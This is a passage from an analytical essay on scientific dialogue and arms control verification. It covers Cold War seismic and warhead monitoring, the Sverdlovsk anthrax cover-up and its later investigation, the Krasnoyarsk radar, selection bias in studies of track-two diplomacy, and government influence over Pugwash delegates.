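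The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) brings more countries into this work, some with nuclear weapons and some without. Its participants talked through the dismantlement of a warhead step by step. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports their conclusion that tough challenges remained but that multilateral monitoring should be possible. The summary is a useful record of agreement among specialists from many countries, but it is not a test result. No treaty yet requires a state to dismantle warheads in front of foreign inspectors.

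### Whether demonstrations change minds

The Black Sea experiment largely confirmed what earlier calculations had predicted, but Cochran thought the physics was less important than the public demonstration. In his view, policy-makers ignore even excellent reports but find it hard to ignore a demonstration in front of politicians and the press. Several reporters, three congressmen and the chief Soviet arms negotiator were aboard the *Slava* or its companion ship.

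The best evidence for his view concerns the Kazakh stations. On 8 August 1986, about a month after the Americans arrived, the US House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC claimed that its project had led to the vote by convincing moderate members that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. The stations can't have produced much useful data by then, so if NRDC is right, the members were responding to the Soviet permission rather than to the measurements. Negotiators from the two houses of Congress dropped the measure that autumn.

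Opponents of a test ban took the project seriously too. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an aide to the senior Pentagon official Richard Perle, said that their office had relied on verification as its main public objection to a ban and that NRDC was trying to undermine that objection. Perle called verification a "showstopper". Nawrocki's account is better evidence than NRDC's own claims because he had no reason to flatter the project. Von Hippel thought that such experiments forced opponents to defend testing on its merits. He also thought that this one probably had more political impact than Gorbachev's moratorium because it showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil.

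Even with the objection about verification removed, the United States kept testing until 1992, by which time President George H. W. Bush was defending tests as necessary for the weapons' safety and reliability. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification had never been the main obstacle. If so, the demonstrations showed that the verification argument was weak but did not address the stronger reasons for testing.

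The *Slava* test is weak evidence for Cochran's view. In September 1989, two months after the test, American and Soviet officials set aside their dispute over cruise missiles so they could work on the rest of their treaty. Cochran wrote to General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggesting that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore. Powell replied in December with three objections, including that nobody had found an effective way to verify such an arrangement.

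In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would take these weapons off its surface ships anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge a week later. A failed coup in Moscow that August had left Washington worried about who controlled Soviet warheads. The two navies carried out the pledges over about two years, without a treaty, joint inspections or detector checks on launch tubes.

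## Cases where contact between scientists gave false assurance

On the *Slava*, American scientists held a detector next to the object they were examining. In the 1980s, by contrast, the Americans investigating a suspicious anthrax outbreak could only talk to Soviet doctors in Moscow, 1,400 kilometres from where it had happened. Although they were experienced scientists, they came home inclined to believe a false account.

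### The tainted-meat account

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch through the skin, by eating infected meat or by inhaling spores. In April and May 1979 it killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Early in 1980 an émigré magazine and then Western newspapers reported an accident at a military laboratory there. If the military was developing anthrax as a weapon, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The US government asked for an explanation that March, and the Soviet government replied that people had caught the disease by eating meat from sick animals.

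The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical of the accident theory, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified American documents (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Most of the intelligence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had worked in the city that spring had noticed nothing unusual.

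Soviet officials turned down Meselson's requests to visit until 1986. That July the secretary-general of Pugwash passed on a new request to a Soviet ambassador, and an invitation came within seven weeks. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) describes three days of talks with four doctors who had dealt with the epidemic.

The doctors told him that a plant at Aramil, 15 kilometres from the city, had made a 29-ton batch of animal feed from slaughterhouse waste without sterilising it properly. According to their account, the feed went on sale on 25 March, the first animal fell ill on 29 March, and some owners illegally sold meat from sick animals. They said that 79 of the 96 people who caught anthrax had the intestinal form, and 64 of those died, while the other 17 had skin infections and survived. They also said that laboratory tests had found the same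 strain in the feed, the meat and the patients. Vladimir Nikiforov, who had organised the treatment, showed photographs of damaged intestines and said that the victims' lungs were undamaged.

### Why careful people found it plausible

Much of this fitted what specialists already knew. The doctors listed 156 outbreaks of animal anthrax in the region between 1949 and 1978. Contaminated bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in and around Ohio in 1952. The Soviet side also presented leaflets from April 1979 warning residents not to buy uninspected meat. New patients had kept arriving for six weeks, which a single cloud of spores seemed unable to explain, because specialists then thought that anyone who inhaled anthrax spores would fall ill within about six days.

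The American government's version also had obvious weaknesses. The Defense Intelligence Agency described an explosion that had released up to 10 kilograms of dry spores, and cited reports of 1,000 or more cases. Another American charge, that Soviet allies had used a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, had lost most of its credibility, partly because of Meselson's research. He had good reason to distrust the agencies, but their mistakes were not evidence that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

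In April 1988 Meselson brought three Soviet medical officials to the United States, where they spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) called their account of a natural outbreak plausible and suggested that further Soviet openness might remove any reasonable doubt about it. The next year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

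Einsel (1988), an American intelligence officer, drew the opposite conclusion from the same Soviet figures in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. He pointed out that two-thirds of the patients were men, nearly all were adults, and supposedly no household had more than one case. This looked to him much more like an accident that had struck people at work than like families sharing bad meat.

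The household figure deserved more attention than it got. Suppose 1,000 people, living as 500 couples, ate the meat and 79 of them fell ill at random. On average, both partners would fall ill in about three couples (500 × 0.079² ≈ 3.1), and the chance that this would happen in no couple is about 4%. If 3,000 people ate the meat and 79 fell ill, that chance rises to about 35%. The Soviet doctors thought that hundreds or even a few thousand people had eaten infected meat, so the household figure was a warning sign, though well short of proof.

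The Soviet account also changed within six weeks. In October 1986 Joshua Lederberg, president of Rockefeller University, led an American delegation to a meeting on biological weapons with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Nikiforov told the delegation that perhaps ten families had more than one case. The National Academy of Sciences (1986), which had sent the delegation, recorded this as new information. The Americans had not yet received Meselson's notes, so they could not confront Nikiforov with the discrepancy.

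In notes on the meeting, Lederberg (1986) wrote that he was left in "very little doubt" that the doctors had treated intestinal anthrax. He thought the US government would be very imprudent to keep citing the epidemic as evidence of a violation. But he saw that the doctors' evidence had no bearing on what the military laboratory was doing, and he suggested asking whether Moscow would allow some form of inspection there.

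### A line of victims

Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, was president of Russia by 1992. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. In June Meselson finally reached the city with a team that included Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors from the 1986 talks.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the epidemic from other sources. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the government had used to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors or their families, and relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

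In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where the victims had been. For the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, they placed most workers at their jobs, and pensioners and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

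The team inferred the date from five men who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for military reservists at an army base next to Compound 19. (In 1986 the doctors had told Meselson that there were no cases among military personnel.) The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April. Between the start of the classes and that illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, the city's airport reported wind from that direction less than 2% of the time, so its direction on 2 April would be roughly a one-in-fifty coincidence if the wind had nothing to do with the outbreak.

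Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19. All six villages, and a cluster of patients in the southern suburbs, lay along the path of one day's wind. Contaminated feed could explain the sick sheep, and a market in the suburbs could explain the patients there, but it is much harder to explain with contaminated meat why both lay along that path.

The autopsies also provided evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. Local pathologists had kept notes and specimens, and they published their findings in 1993. In the 1980s, the Soviet delegation had shown the Americans photographs from the same autopsies, but mostly of intestines.

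A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill near the fence than further away. The team answered with a standard model of how a cloud spreads. Between 300 metres and 3 kilometres downwind, the dose along the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40. But the cloud also becomes about ten times wider and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four. Experiments on monkeys offered an explanation for the outbreak's six-week duration, as spores had survived in the lungs for many weeks and some animals fell ill only after about 90 days.

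The size of the release is much less certain. About 2% of the workers in the factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres downwind, had died. An average dose of nine spores could kill 2% of people if they differ greatly in how easily they catch anthrax, but it would take about 150 times as many if everyone is equally susceptible. The team therefore estimated that anything from a few milligrams to nearly a gram had escaped. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure of 10 kilograms is at least 10,000 times higher. American weapons specialists ridiculed the team's low estimate, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

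This disagreement matters because the convention allows defensive research, and a gram of spores could come from a vaccine laboratory. The map of victims showed where the spores came from but not why the military had them, which the team said was still unknown.

### What the Soviet scientists knew

Milton Leitenberg, who studies the history of biological weapons, told Congress that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). The programme became illegal when the convention came into force in March 1975.

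*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Soviet biological weapons programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. The non-military sites worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Meselson's hosts in 1986 came from the health ministry and Lederberg's from the Academy, so both Americans sought reassurance from institutions that were helping to hide the programme.

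The people who met Lederberg's delegation may not have been lying. Leitenberg blames a small group of senior scientists in the Soviet Academy of Sciences for keeping the biological weapons programme going. Former participants and historians often name the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as its main promoter. He directed the institute where the delegation met, though he was abroad at the time. The evidence against him relies heavily on other people's recollections.

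The evidence about the others is thinner. Some Soviet delegates told the Americans that they had first heard about Sverdlovsk in a briefing for the meeting. Yampolskaya said that she had known nothing about how investigators traced the infection until a colleague explained it to Meselson in front of her. Her later work on the 1994 paper makes this easier to believe. Nikiforov may have believed his own account, or he may have chosen his photographs to mislead. Pyotr Burgasov was the deputy health minister in charge of the response, so he was probably better placed to know the truth. A defence ministry official attended the October meeting but did not speak.

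The decision to keep lying is much better documented. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published papers from a Communist Party official's files. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. That December Soviet officials decided to keep attributing what happened at Sverdlovsk to natural causes. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected, and the foreign ministry withdrew the wording within a day.

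In May, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective history of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. In such a system, a scientist could pass on a false assurance in good faith, and perhaps the president could too.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The large radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 was much easier to judge. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was deep in Siberia. The Soviet government claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. Asked about it in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (1986), Velikhov gave his government's explanation and was careful to label it as official.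 He had helped NRDC set up its seismic stations in Kazakhstan that same year and kept his promises to the Americans about seismometers, but he was no more reliable than his government about the radar.

In early September 1987, three American congressmen toured the Krasnoyarsk site. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the trip grew out of contacts between the NRDC and Soviet scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* reports that the party, which included a physicist and an engineer, spent almost four hours there. One of the congressmen, Thomas Downey, claimed they had set an irreversible precedent for verification. The State Department welcomed the visit but said such tours were no substitute for effective verification.

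Satellites had already shown the main evidence, the radar's location and direction, so the visitors did not uncover the violation. A senator said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* that the radar was identical to one at Pechora, which the Soviets admitted was for early warning. The senator also quoted a CIA statement that Soviet officials had been indicating for several years that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty.

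The visit opened the way to more access. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that by December an official American team was photographing radar equipment near Moscow and Gomel that Washington also considered illegal. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. By then the United States had made the radar's removal a condition of any new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. This pressure, and the fact that the radar could not be hidden, explain the admission better than the four-hour tour does.

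In August 1990, less than ten months later, Shevardnadze met the American secretary of state with a prepared statement that said "We have no biological weapons." This was false, even though he had been honest about the radar.

### Whether trust can stand in for inspection

A scientist's assurance is useful only if the scientist knows the facts and is free to state them. This remains so even if people who have worked together for years can tell when a colleague is lying and a scientist has a reputation to lose, which is the best argument for trust and may well be true.

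An outsider learns little from witnesses whom the government has picked, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking a natural outbreak and an accident equally likely. If the outbreak was natural, the doctors will say so. If it was an accident, doctors chosen by the government will still call it natural perhaps nine times out of ten. Hearing that account should then raise the outsider's confidence in a natural outbreak only from 50% to about 53% (1 ÷ 1.9). If independent witnesses would give the false account only two times in ten, hearing it from them should raise that confidence to about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2).

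The investigators worked under very different conditions in the three cases:

| | Moscow talks, 1986 | Krasnoyarsk, 1987 | Sverdlovsk, 1992–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Photographs that the hosts selected | The radar and years of satellite images | Graves, autopsy specimens and weather records |
| Interviews | Doctors and officials from the ministry | Of little importance | Families, survivors and local doctors |
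| Site | Moscow only | The site in dispute | The city, but not Compound 19 |
| Return | If the hosts agreed | Satellites kept watching | One further visit, by invitation |

Being able to interview families freely probably made the most difference at Sverdlovsk. Meselson told The Scientist (*Matthew Meselson*) that families welcomed the women who interviewed them with tea and cake. One family showed them a diary that confirmed when the reservists' classes began. To maintain the story that meat caused the outbreak, the authorities would by then have had to coach dozens of households and forge wind records, some of which were in an archive in Colorado.

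The ability to return also mattered, because the second visit, in August 1993, let the team fill the last gaps in its map. When Lederberg's group questioned Nikiforov in October 1986, it did not yet have Meselson's notes, so it could not easily ask him why the answer about households had changed.

The choice of site is the easiest of these for a host to manipulate. By 1989 NRDC groups had toured five sensitive Soviet sites with Gorbachev's personal approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. None of the five was part of the biological weapons programme. When British and American experts visited some of that programme's institutes in January 1991, after long official negotiations, they left more suspicious, even though their hosts still denied everything.

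Defenders of the earlier talks reply, with some justification, that without the talks nobody would have carried out the later investigation. Meselson had been asking to visit since the early 1980s. Yampolskaya became a co-author, and Burgasov handed over documents about the dead livestock. Several members of the team had attended the 1988 lectures and thought the Soviet case plausible but in need of more evidence. Neither Meselson nor Lederberg had claimed that trust could replace inspection, and Meselson's 1988 article called on both countries to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

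The talks had not got anyone into Sverdlovsk by the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian journalists had been questioning the official story since 1990, a member of parliament supplied the list of the dead, a local university issued the invitation, and Yeltsin had already blamed the military. So another competent team could probably have drawn the same map, though perhaps later and with less help from the doctors. Any gain in speed and cooperation has to be weighed against the added credibility that respected scientists gave a false account for about six years, though the harm was limited because American intelligence never believed it.

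The investigation also depended on an accident. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers at Compound 19 had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. If they had replaced it, nobody would have died downwind, and Meselson's team would have had no deaths to map. The West learned the full scale of the programme from defectors. Frontline reported that Western inspectors had still never entered Compound 19. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Russia has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme.

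## Comparisons across many dialogues

The missile defence talks and the Sverdlovsk affair are well known because so much seemed to depend on them. Researchers need to compare many dialogues, including forgotten ones, to estimate how often scientists persuade or mislead a government. Few have tried, and most of their work concerns peace talks between warring groups.

### Official, unofficial and combined mediation

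Böhmelt (2010) comes closest to a statistical test in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*. He compared whether mediation had an effective outcome across a large set of conflicts when it was done by states and international organisations, by private people and non-governmental organisations, or by both together. Official mediators tended to do best, which he attributed to their leverage and resources. Unlike a university, a government can offer aid or threaten sanctions.

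Combining official and unofficial mediation could work better than either alone. Founders Pledge puts the success rate of combined efforts at 1.2 times that of official mediation alone. For instance, if official mediators succeeded in 40 out of 100 conflicts, adding an unofficial track would raise that to 48.

Conflicts that get a mediator differ from those that don't, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model. One part of the model estimates how likely each conflict was to attract mediation, and the other estimates whether the mediation worked. In the standard version, the expected result for a mediated conflict is *Xβ* + *ρσλ*. *Xβ* is the part explained by measurable factors, such as the type of mediator, and *ρσλ* is the correction for selection. *λ* is larger for conflicts that were unlikely to get a mediator, *σ* is the spread of the unmeasured causes of success, and *ρ* is their correlation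 with the unmeasured causes of getting a mediator. If exhausted armies are more likely both to invite a mediator and to make peace, and the researcher hasn't measured exhaustion, *ρ* is positive and the model subtracts some of the apparent success.

The correction matters because mediators tend to go to the harder conflicts, so a raw comparison could make them look less effective than they are. It adjusts for which conflicts get a mediator, but does not by itself adjust for which of those conflicts attract both officials and private groups. The factor of 1.2 depends on that second selection, and private groups may prefer conflicts where the official talks are already going well. Founders Pledge, which funds such dialogues and presumably has an interest in the figure being right, calls it weak evidence for much the same reason.

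### What happens to ideas after the meeting

In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Çuhadar (2009) compared four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. She counted an initiative as successful if its ideas influenced negotiations or policy. She chose initiatives with similar types of conflict and methods of dialogue, so that these could not explain differences in success.

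*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), a review of the evidence for USIP, summarises one researcher's study of how ideas moved from workshops into official talks. Transfer tended to fail when ideas reached only one of the two sides, even if the participants were close to their leaders. It also failed when leaders were unwilling to press the ideas in the negotiations. American and other official mediators were important in carrying ideas into the official talks. The main weakness is that the study covers only four cases, all from a single conflict in which the official peace process later collapsed.

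Kaye's 2007 RAND study compared regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. She judged them by how far ideas spread from the participants into wider debate and then into policy. She thought the main effect in the Middle East was a large network of influential people who had become more open to cooperation on security. This is a real result, but what the network changed is hard to determine because there is no comparable Middle East without dialogues. In a separate paper, *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Kaye noted that most research on the subject came from specialists in conflict resolution.

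Specialists who compare dialogues mostly study outcomes other than verifiable commitments. A 2016 review of more than 100 dialogue projects funded by the United States Institute of Peace found that over half aimed to improve relationships, while a little over 30% aimed to produce proposals for officials. Fisher and colleagues report that participants usually gain empathy and trust, though some studies find that these gains fade after people go home, especially if the conflict continues. Few researchers have run randomised trials. In one experiment on contact between religious groups in conflict, prejudice hardly changed, but participants became more generous and discriminated less.

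A 2006 meta-analysis of research on contact between groups found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. The square of this is about 0.046, so contact accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in prejudice. Many of the underlying studies were of students, and a defence ministry's position on inspections depends on more than its experts' prejudices. Founders Pledge decided not to rely on this literature, which seems right.

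### Only the winners get a book

Suppose there have been 100 dialogues and five of them changed a government's policy. Historians write about all five, but about only five of the 95 failures. Someone who reads all the histories will conclude that half of all dialogues work, when the true figure is 5%.

A reader who knows mainly about the successful dialogues may draw the wrong conclusion about why they worked. If 5 of 100 dialogues succeeded and all five had a participant who knew the prime minister, that connection will look like the reason they succeeded. But perhaps 60 of the 95 failures also had such a participant, and nobody has written about most of those failures.

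Some research has this problem by design. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) compared five cases, all successes. Harvard Kennedy School's *Why It Worked* project is a recent and much larger example. More than 300 armed conflicts have broken out since 1946, and few have ended in a comprehensive agreement that held. The project's researchers looked for what those few had in common. According to Tom LoBianco, they chose six conflicts that had each lasted more than 20 years and had a large imbalance of power and an ethnic or national cause. Five university teams examined them, including one at Ottawa that included Peter Jones and studied the informal talks.

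Palmiano Federer, Giannone and colleagues (2025) drew the findings together. They recommend thinking about effectiveness instead of success, and name four groups of interacting factors: the structure and design of the process, power and relationships, religion and identity, and land and resources. This may well help someone planning a negotiation, but to estimate the odds that informal talks will help, the team would also need to find out how many of the failed peace processes had them.

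Jones acknowledges this difficulty in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, noting that no two processes are the same, that researchers are often studying different things, and that critics can also choose unrepresentative cases to attack. He judges a process more as a practitioner would, by whether and how it made progress. The University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy* describes his research as an analysis of past conflicts where progress occurred, such as Northern Ireland and South Africa. Such cases are useful for learning how to run a dialogue but are a poor guide to how often dialogues succeed.

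### Dialogues and agreements can share a cause

Rival governments are more likely to let their scientists meet, and to sign agreements, when relations are improving. This can make dialogues look more effective than they are. In an invented example with 100 periods of good relations and 100 of bad relations, governments reach an agreement in 40% of the good periods and 5% of the bad ones, whether or not a dialogue takes place. Dialogues take place in 80 of the good periods and 20 of the bad ones. Governments therefore reach an agreement in 33% of the periods with a dialogue and 12% of those without, even though the dialogues make no difference.

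| | Good periods | Bad periods | Agreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a dialogue | 80 | 20 | 32 + 1 = 33 | 33% |
| Without a dialogue | 20 | 80 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 12% |

In this example, dialogues appear to make an agreement nearly three times as likely, although they have no effect. A much smaller imbalance would produce a factor of 1.2. If dialogues took place in 56 of the good periods and 44 of the bad ones, the agreement rate would be 24.6% with dialogues and 20.4% without them.

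Official talks are hard to evaluate for the same reason. Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research institute in Barcelona, counted 22 armed conflicts with peace negotiations in 2025 and 18 without. If the conflicts with negotiations end sooner than the others, the negotiators will deserve some of the credit, but enemies who agree to negotiate were probably closer to peace already.

A researcher can reduce the distortion by comparing periods of good relations only with other periods of good relations. This requires a measure of relations from before the dialogue began and enough cases in each group, but there have been few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals.

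### Talks that leave no record

Participants speak more freely if nobody will quote them. Confidentiality is probably worthwhile, but it leaves researchers with very little evidence. An official may hear an idea over dinner and put it in a memorandum six months later without saying where it came from. A historian who finds the memorandum will credit the ministry. If the professor who suggested the idea writes a memoir first, the historian may credit the professor, whose account may be wrong.

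The evidence that a dialogue succeeded can be thin. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials, afraid of an imminent American attack, sent warnings through unofficial dialogues. The warnings reached the Pentagon, and its leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. If this account is accurate, the dialogues were very valuable. But it is one person's recollection, given anonymously to an organisation that funds such talks, and other channels may have carried the same warnings.

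Researchers often have no option but to rely on interviews. Paffenholz (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, used them to study the wars in Yemen and Syria, and included an appendix on the difficulty of tracking transfer. De Vries and Maoz, in *Tracking for peace*, asked Israeli-Jewish participants about their experience of talks with Palestinians and identified obstacles to political influence. Participants know things that no archive contains, but they rarely see what happened to their ideas inside a ministry, and an interview with one side cannot show whether the other side's officials heard those ideas.

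Organisers could deposit each proposal with an archive on the day the meeting ends and seal it for ten years. This would preserve confidentiality and give historians a dated text to compare with later official positions. Çuhadar and Dayton, in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, found that practitioners did little planning even for getting their ideas to officials, which may help explain why few have planned to check whether those ideas arrived.

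### Can a few large successes pay for the rest?

Many philanthropists accept that most dialogues change nothing and fund them anyway. They argue that almost all the benefit of policy work comes from a few huge successes, just as a venture capitalist can lose money on most companies and still do well.

Dialogues cost little compared with what they might achieve. Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. A dialogue that meets twice a year for five years at $200,000 a session costs $2 million, a little less than the first year of NRDC's seismic project in Kazakhstan. Suppose an agreement that lowers the risk of nuclear war is worth $10 billion, which may be far too low. The dialogue is then worth funding if it raises the chance of that agreement by more than 1 in 5,000.

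No realistic number of failures could count against such a claim. If 100 dialogues in a row achieved nothing, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since the chance of 100 straight failures at that rate is about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 5,000 with the same confidence would take about 15,000 straight failures. One could make the same argument for almost any other project with a small chance of preventing a war, so a funder still has to ask whether the $2 million would do more good elsewhere, for instance in a joint test of detectors.

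Large harms count in the same way. A dialogue that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of securing a good treaty, and the same chance of persuading a government to trust a dangerous one, has an expected value of about zero before subtracting the cost of holding it.

So it matters how rare the successes are. Founders Pledge gives three historical examples of unofficial talks that grew into official ones: Pugwash, the psychologist Herbert Kelman's meetings between Israelis and Palestinians before the Oslo Accords, and the American talks with Iran. It also warns that self-promotion makes some of these claims hard to evaluate. If each had an even chance of having made a decisive difference, which is about right for Pugwash and the ABM Treaty and generous for Iran, we should expect 1.5 real successes. Nobody has a complete list of dialogues, but the success rate would be 1.5% if there were 100 comparable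 ones and 0.3% if there were 500. Other successes may remain secret, which would raise the rate, but it is hard to get much above a few percent without counting friendlier relations as a success.

Funders could improve these odds if they could recognise promising dialogues in advance. The literature describes many signs to look for, and *Incorporating Best Practices into Design and Facilitation of Track Two Initiatives* (d'Estrée and Fox, 2021) provides a checklist. Fisher and colleagues cite research that recommends having a senior politician as the dialogue's patron. They also cite David Capie's study of Southeast Asia, which found transfer most likely in times of change, when leaders want new ideas. But Çuhadar and Dayton found that practitioners' beliefs about what helps transfer had not yet been validated.

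Even a good predictor of success may not help funders much. Suppose two dialogues in 100 succeed, both with excellent access to leaders, and 30 of the failures have equally good access. A funder who backs only the well-connected dialogues raises the success rate from 2% to only about 6% (2 ÷ 32). Access also creates what the political scientist Herman Kraft calls an autonomy dilemma, in which participants close to officials get better information and more influence but become less critical.

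Timing is probably the more important sign, but it is harder to use because few people predict when a government will start looking for new ideas. This favours keeping a few well-connected dialogues going through bad years, so that they already exist when a leader becomes interested. That is a reasonable case for modest funding, but not a reason to expect much from any particular dialogue.

### How much carries over from peace talks to technology

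*Blueprints and Blind Spots* (2026) reviews 395 academic articles on peace mediation from the past 60 years. Only some of this literature applies to dialogues on technology.

Böhmelt's main finding, that mediators succeed through leverage and resources, applies least well here because American and Soviet physicists usually met without a mediator. The research on prejudice is not much more useful, since delegations that like each other can still disagree about how many earthquakes could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton explosion.

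The findings on transfer are more relevant, because they are mainly about how governments treat advice from outsiders. An idea that reaches only one government is as likely to fail in arms control as in a peace process, and uninterested leaders can ignore technical experts such as seismologists as easily as they can ignore mediators.

New data can settle part of a dispute about technology, an advantage that most peace talks lack. By the early 1970s, better records had shown that the American pessimists of 1959 were wrong about earthquakes. No instrument could settle who should govern Jerusalem. Whether the method worked is therefore a useful measure of success for a technical dialogue, though the peace literature hardly needs it.

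But a measurable subject may not make leaders more willing to listen. Experts can measure far more of what matters about shared water than about Jerusalem, yet Çuhadar found similarities in how ideas from the two sets of talks reached the negotiations. She studied only four initiatives, so the evidence is weak. Her measure of success, like the others here, covers influence or agreement but not whether the talks produced a verifiable commitment.

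## How government sponsorship affects scientific independence

Experts who are close to their leaders tend to have more influence, but a government that gives them access can also choose, pay and dismiss them. A sponsor rarely needs to falsify a finding, because it can get a convenient answer by inviting people who already believe it or by leaving an awkward question off the agenda. Nearly every commission, dialogue or inspectorate on dangerous technology depends on governments for something, so it helps to identify exactly what each one needs from them.

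### Five things to check

An outsider can check five parts of a group's independence separately:

1. **Selection.** Who chooses the experts, and can the sponsor reject one?
2. **Money.** Who pays, and could the group carry on if that sponsor stopped?
3. **Secrets.** Who decides what the experts may see, and what must they promise in return?
4. **Text.** Who can change or block the conclusions?
5. **Dissent.** What happens to an expert who disagrees in public?

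A group can do well on four of these and still mislead people because of the fifth. Matthew Meselson could publish whatever he liked about the Sverdlovsk epidemic, but in 1986 his Soviet hosts decided which photographs he saw. Most groups have written rules on selection, money and text, which makes these easier to check than the treatment of dissenters, which outsiders can see only when somebody dissents. If a group has never had a public quarrel, it may be tolerant, or its sponsor may have chosen members who were unlikely to disagree.

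### How delegates came to Pugwash

The Soviet, Czechoslovak and Chinese governments picked their Pugwash delegates for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). The Chinese and Czechoslovak delegates also received specific instructions and goals (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). China used the conferences to improve its image abroad. After 1960, as it quarrelled with the Soviet Union and built its own nuclear bomb, it sent no delegates until the mid-1980s.

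Western governments did not choose delegates in this way, but the Western delegates were not a random sample of scientists either. A Continuing Committee, at first three Britons, an American and a Soviet physicist, decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. It wanted Western participants from both the left and the right, including some with government connections, so that critics could not dismiss the conferences as a Soviet front. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist, helped organise the first conference and attended it, but the organisers left him out of the official count to make the meeting look more moderate. Histories therefore usually give 22 participants instead of 23.

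Kraft and Sachse report that by the early 1960s the committee regarded Bertrand Russell, Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. A Western scientist who lost an invitation could still publish. The Soviet government, by contrast, barred Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, from secret work after he published an essay abroad in 1968 calling for cooperation with the West. It sent him into internal exile in 1980.

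### The British government's change of mind

In the late 1950s the Foreign Office considered the Pugwash conferences little better than communist propaganda. Kraft and colleagues describe three of the British founders, Bertrand Russell, Joseph Rotblat and Cecil Powell, as outsiders whom the government and the nuclear establishment regarded with suspicion.

Officials then became more interested in who attended. John Cockcroft, a senior figure in Britain's atomic energy programme, suggested people to invite to a conference in 1958. The Foreign Office also tried to gain more control over the British group, but could not sway Rotblat, its organiser. One official, who thought the group needed a new organiser, complained that Rotblat ignored the Foreign Office's views. Rotblat remained secretary-general of the whole organisation until 1973.

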